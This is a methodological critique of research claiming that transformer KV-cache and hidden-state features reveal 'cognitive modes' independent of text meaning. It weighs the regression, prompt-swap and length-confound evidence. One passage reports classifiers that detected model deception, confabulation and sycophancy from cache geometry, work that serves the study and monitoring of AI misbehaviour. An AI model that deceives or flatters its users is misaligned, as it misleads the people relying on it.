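
When each input is used with the method that works better for it, the comparison is 78% against 68%. With 100 answers, that 10-point difference has a standard error of about 6 points if the two methods make unrelated errors. The internal features may well be better, but this is much weaker evidence than a comparison of 78% against 14%.

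### Whether the signal is orthogonal to meaning

Internal features and text embeddings have different coordinates, so they cannot be perpendicular in the geometric sense used for projections. The author claims something closer to statistical independence and offers three results as evidence.

The first is a regression that tried to predict each of the 366 features from the text. The median R² was −1.11, and the author describes 363 features as "anti-predicted". R² compares the regression's squared error with the error from always predicting the mean:

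R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)².

An R² of −1.11 means that the regression's squared error was 2.11 times that of always predicting the mean. It doesn't mean that the text and the features are negatively related, or unrelated. If 60 normally distributed predictors determined half the variance of a feature, an unpenalised regression fitted to 80 answers would still have an R² of about −1.2 on new ones, because it would fit so much noise. The experiment used ridge regression, which penalises large weights. With a strong enough penalty, the predictions would approach the mean and R² would approach zero. A strongly negative value therefore suggests that the penalty was too weak or that the training topics were a poor guide to the new ones.

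A footnote in the paper reports a Mantel correlation of 0.40 between the internal features and the text's meaning, which is direct evidence that the two are not independent. A Mantel correlation measures whether pairs of texts that are far apart in one representation are also far apart in another. The author accepts that topic explains more of the variation in the full set of features than mode does, and claims orthogonality only for the subspace that remains after contrastive projection. That narrower claim needs its own test, because the regression predicted the individual features rather than the coordinates of that subspace.

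The third result is that adding sentence embeddings to the internal features corrected five predictions and spoiled four. McNemar's test, which compares two classifiers on the same examples, gives p = 1.000 for this difference. The result is consistent with the embeddings merely duplicating what the internal features already contained. But the test has little power here, because at least eight of the nine changed predictions would have to go the same way for p to fall below 0.05. A more relevant test would be to add internal features to the best text classifier and see whether it improves.

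### The prompt swap

A commenter on the post objected that the method seemed only to train a classifier to tell prompts about X from prompts about Y, and could not see how that would pick out anything orthogonal to meaning. The author replied that the classifier was tested on topics it had never seen, that text baselines had failed, and that a prompt-swap test had ruled out that the classifier was detecting the prompt.

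In that test, the system prompt contained an instruction to reason Socratically, but the user's message overrode it with a request for linear exposition, which the model followed. Although the Socratic instruction was still in the cache, the features of these answers were indistinguishable from those of ordinary linear answers, with a classification accuracy of 50%. The author concludes that the features track what the model does rather than the instructions in its prompt.

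The result is good evidence that the features don't simply detect the Socratic system prompt. However, the swapped prompts also contained a linear instruction after the Socratic one, so a classifier that detected whichever instruction the model was following would give the same result. So would a classifier that detected the style of the answer, since the swapped answers read like linear ones. With 20 answers of each kind, an accuracy of 50% also has a wide 95% confidence interval, roughly 35% to 65%.

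For a fixed model, the prompt and output tokens together determine every internal feature. The author's other claim to the commenter, that the information "is not simply from the prompt or output", can therefore be true only in the weaker sense that the features make the mode easier to read than word counts or sentence embeddings do.

Running each finished answer through the model again, with the same neutral prompt replacing every original prompt, would separate the effects of the prompt and the answer. If a classifier trained and tested on the new features could still identify the mode, the answer alone would be enough; otherwise, the signal would depend on the original prompt.

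### Length and cache geometry

Internal features might also detect text length, which the text baselines might miss. The cache grows with every token, and attention has more tokens to spread over, but standard TF-IDF vectors are scaled to unit norm and contain little information about text length. The author controlled the format of the answers but reports no control for their length. If Socratic answers tended to be longer, the internal features could have identified them partly by their length.

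Length is a central problem in other work on the cache. Edrington, Lyra and Watson (Lyra is an AI system) make much broader claims than the LessWrong author. They tested 16 models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters in over 5,600 trials, and report that analytical, emotional and other "cognitive modes" produce distinct patterns in the singular values of the key cache. Spectral entropy was the measure that worked across the most architectures. It is high when the keys spread evenly over many directions and low when a few directions dominate. Within single models, their classifiers detected deception, confabulation, sycophancy and refusal with AUROCs of 0.93 to 0.995.

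These scores use the residuals from a linear regression of each cache feature on the number of tokens, which corrects for length. The correction assumes that length affects the feature equally in every group of texts.

*Persona Intensity Produces a Dose-Response Shift in KV-Cache Spectral Shape* shows what can happen when that assumption fails. The study gave three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters system prompts that specified a persona at five levels of intensity. After the linear correction, 9 of 16 comparisons were significant, and the largest difference between groups was 2.83 standard deviations. When the correction allowed the effect of length to differ between groups, every AUROC fell below 0.55.

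The paper attributes all the original effects to those different slopes, but the second correction may also remove a real effect of the persona. It subtracts a term for length multiplied by group. If every text had the same length, this term would be the group label multiplied by a constant, and subtracting it would remove the whole difference between groups, whatever its cause. Varying lengths reduce this problem but don't eliminate it. The first correction can leave an effect of length in the data, so neither correction reliably shows whether the persona itself has an effect. Cutting every answer to the same number of tokens before computing the features would be safer.

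The one effect that survived in the persona study was a steady change in the kurtosis of the singular values, which measures how far a few extreme values stand out, with persona intensity (rank correlation 0.67). This result needs confirmation on new data because it appeared in the fourth stage of an analysis that had already produced two false results, one of them caused by extracting the features differently in two arms of the experiment.

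Xing and colleagues offer another kind of evidence that changes in the cache reflect how a model works through a problem. They averaged each token's value vectors over layers, measured the distances and angles between the averages for successive tokens, and used these to predict whether an answer was correct. On TheoremQA, a set of questions that require theorems, these predictions had an AUROC of 0.75 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, compared with at most 0.47 for predictions from measures of the model's confidence.

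The reported gains are larger in Qwen2-7B-Instruct, where the cache features reach an AUROC of up to 0.89, compared with 0.05 for the confidence measures. But an AUROC of 0.05 indicates a strong relationship in the wrong direction. Reversing the best of those measures would give 0.95, so simple confidence was more informative than the cache features in that model.

### A similar study on hidden states

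*Measuring Latent Operator States in Transformer Mid-Layers*, another LessWrong post, is closer to the methods discussed above because it uses hidden states. Its author asked Qwen2.5-0.5B to apply "operators", such as summarising, critiquing or reframing, to varied texts. The features were the directions in which the hidden states changed over the first 32 generated tokens, so every answer had the same length.

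On a partial dataset of 600 examples, a nearest-centroid classifier, which assigns each example to the class with the closest mean, reached an F1 of about 0.61, where chance was 0.33. The signal was strongest in the middle layers and held up on content absent from training. With two classes, this classifier is a linear probe along the difference of means, and with three its boundaries are still linear, so a simple linear method was enough here to recover some information about what the model was doing. The tasks aren't equivalent, though, because a summary and a critique differ visibly, whereas the Llama experiment was designed to make its answers look alike.

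The author also replaced each operator's instruction with the same placeholder. The signal disappeared at layer 0 but survived in the middle layers, which the author takes as evidence of an internal state distinct from the wording of the instruction. However, if the placeholder replaced the instruction throughout the input, only the generated text still differed between operators, so the surviving signal would have to come from that text. A text-only baseline would show how easily a simpler method could detect that signal.

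### The author's confidence and plans for replication

The experiment used one model and small samples, as its author acknowledges. The author doesn't claim that the five modes are natural categories inside the model, and suggests they may instead be points in a continuous space of ways to process a text. The evidence cited is that maps that transferred between runs matched pedagogical with Socratic answers about 76% of the time, deliberative with dialectical 85% and associative with analogical 51%. The members of each pair probably also share wording, so this result needs a text baseline too.

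The author is highly confident that models carry structured information about their processing that is independent of meaning, moderately confident in the account of its structure, and has low confidence that it amounts to a "computational character" that differs between models. The high confidence seems premature, because the experiment tests independence from meaning less well than the rest of the claim.

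The author planned a replication with more samples on a model with 8 billion parameters, but neither its results nor an independent replication seems to have appeared. A failed replication would be hard to interpret, because the author expects to redesign the features for each architecture and admits that almost any negative result could be blamed on poor features. Testing new topics on the original 3B model would avoid this difficulty, since the 366 features and the trained map could stay unchanged.
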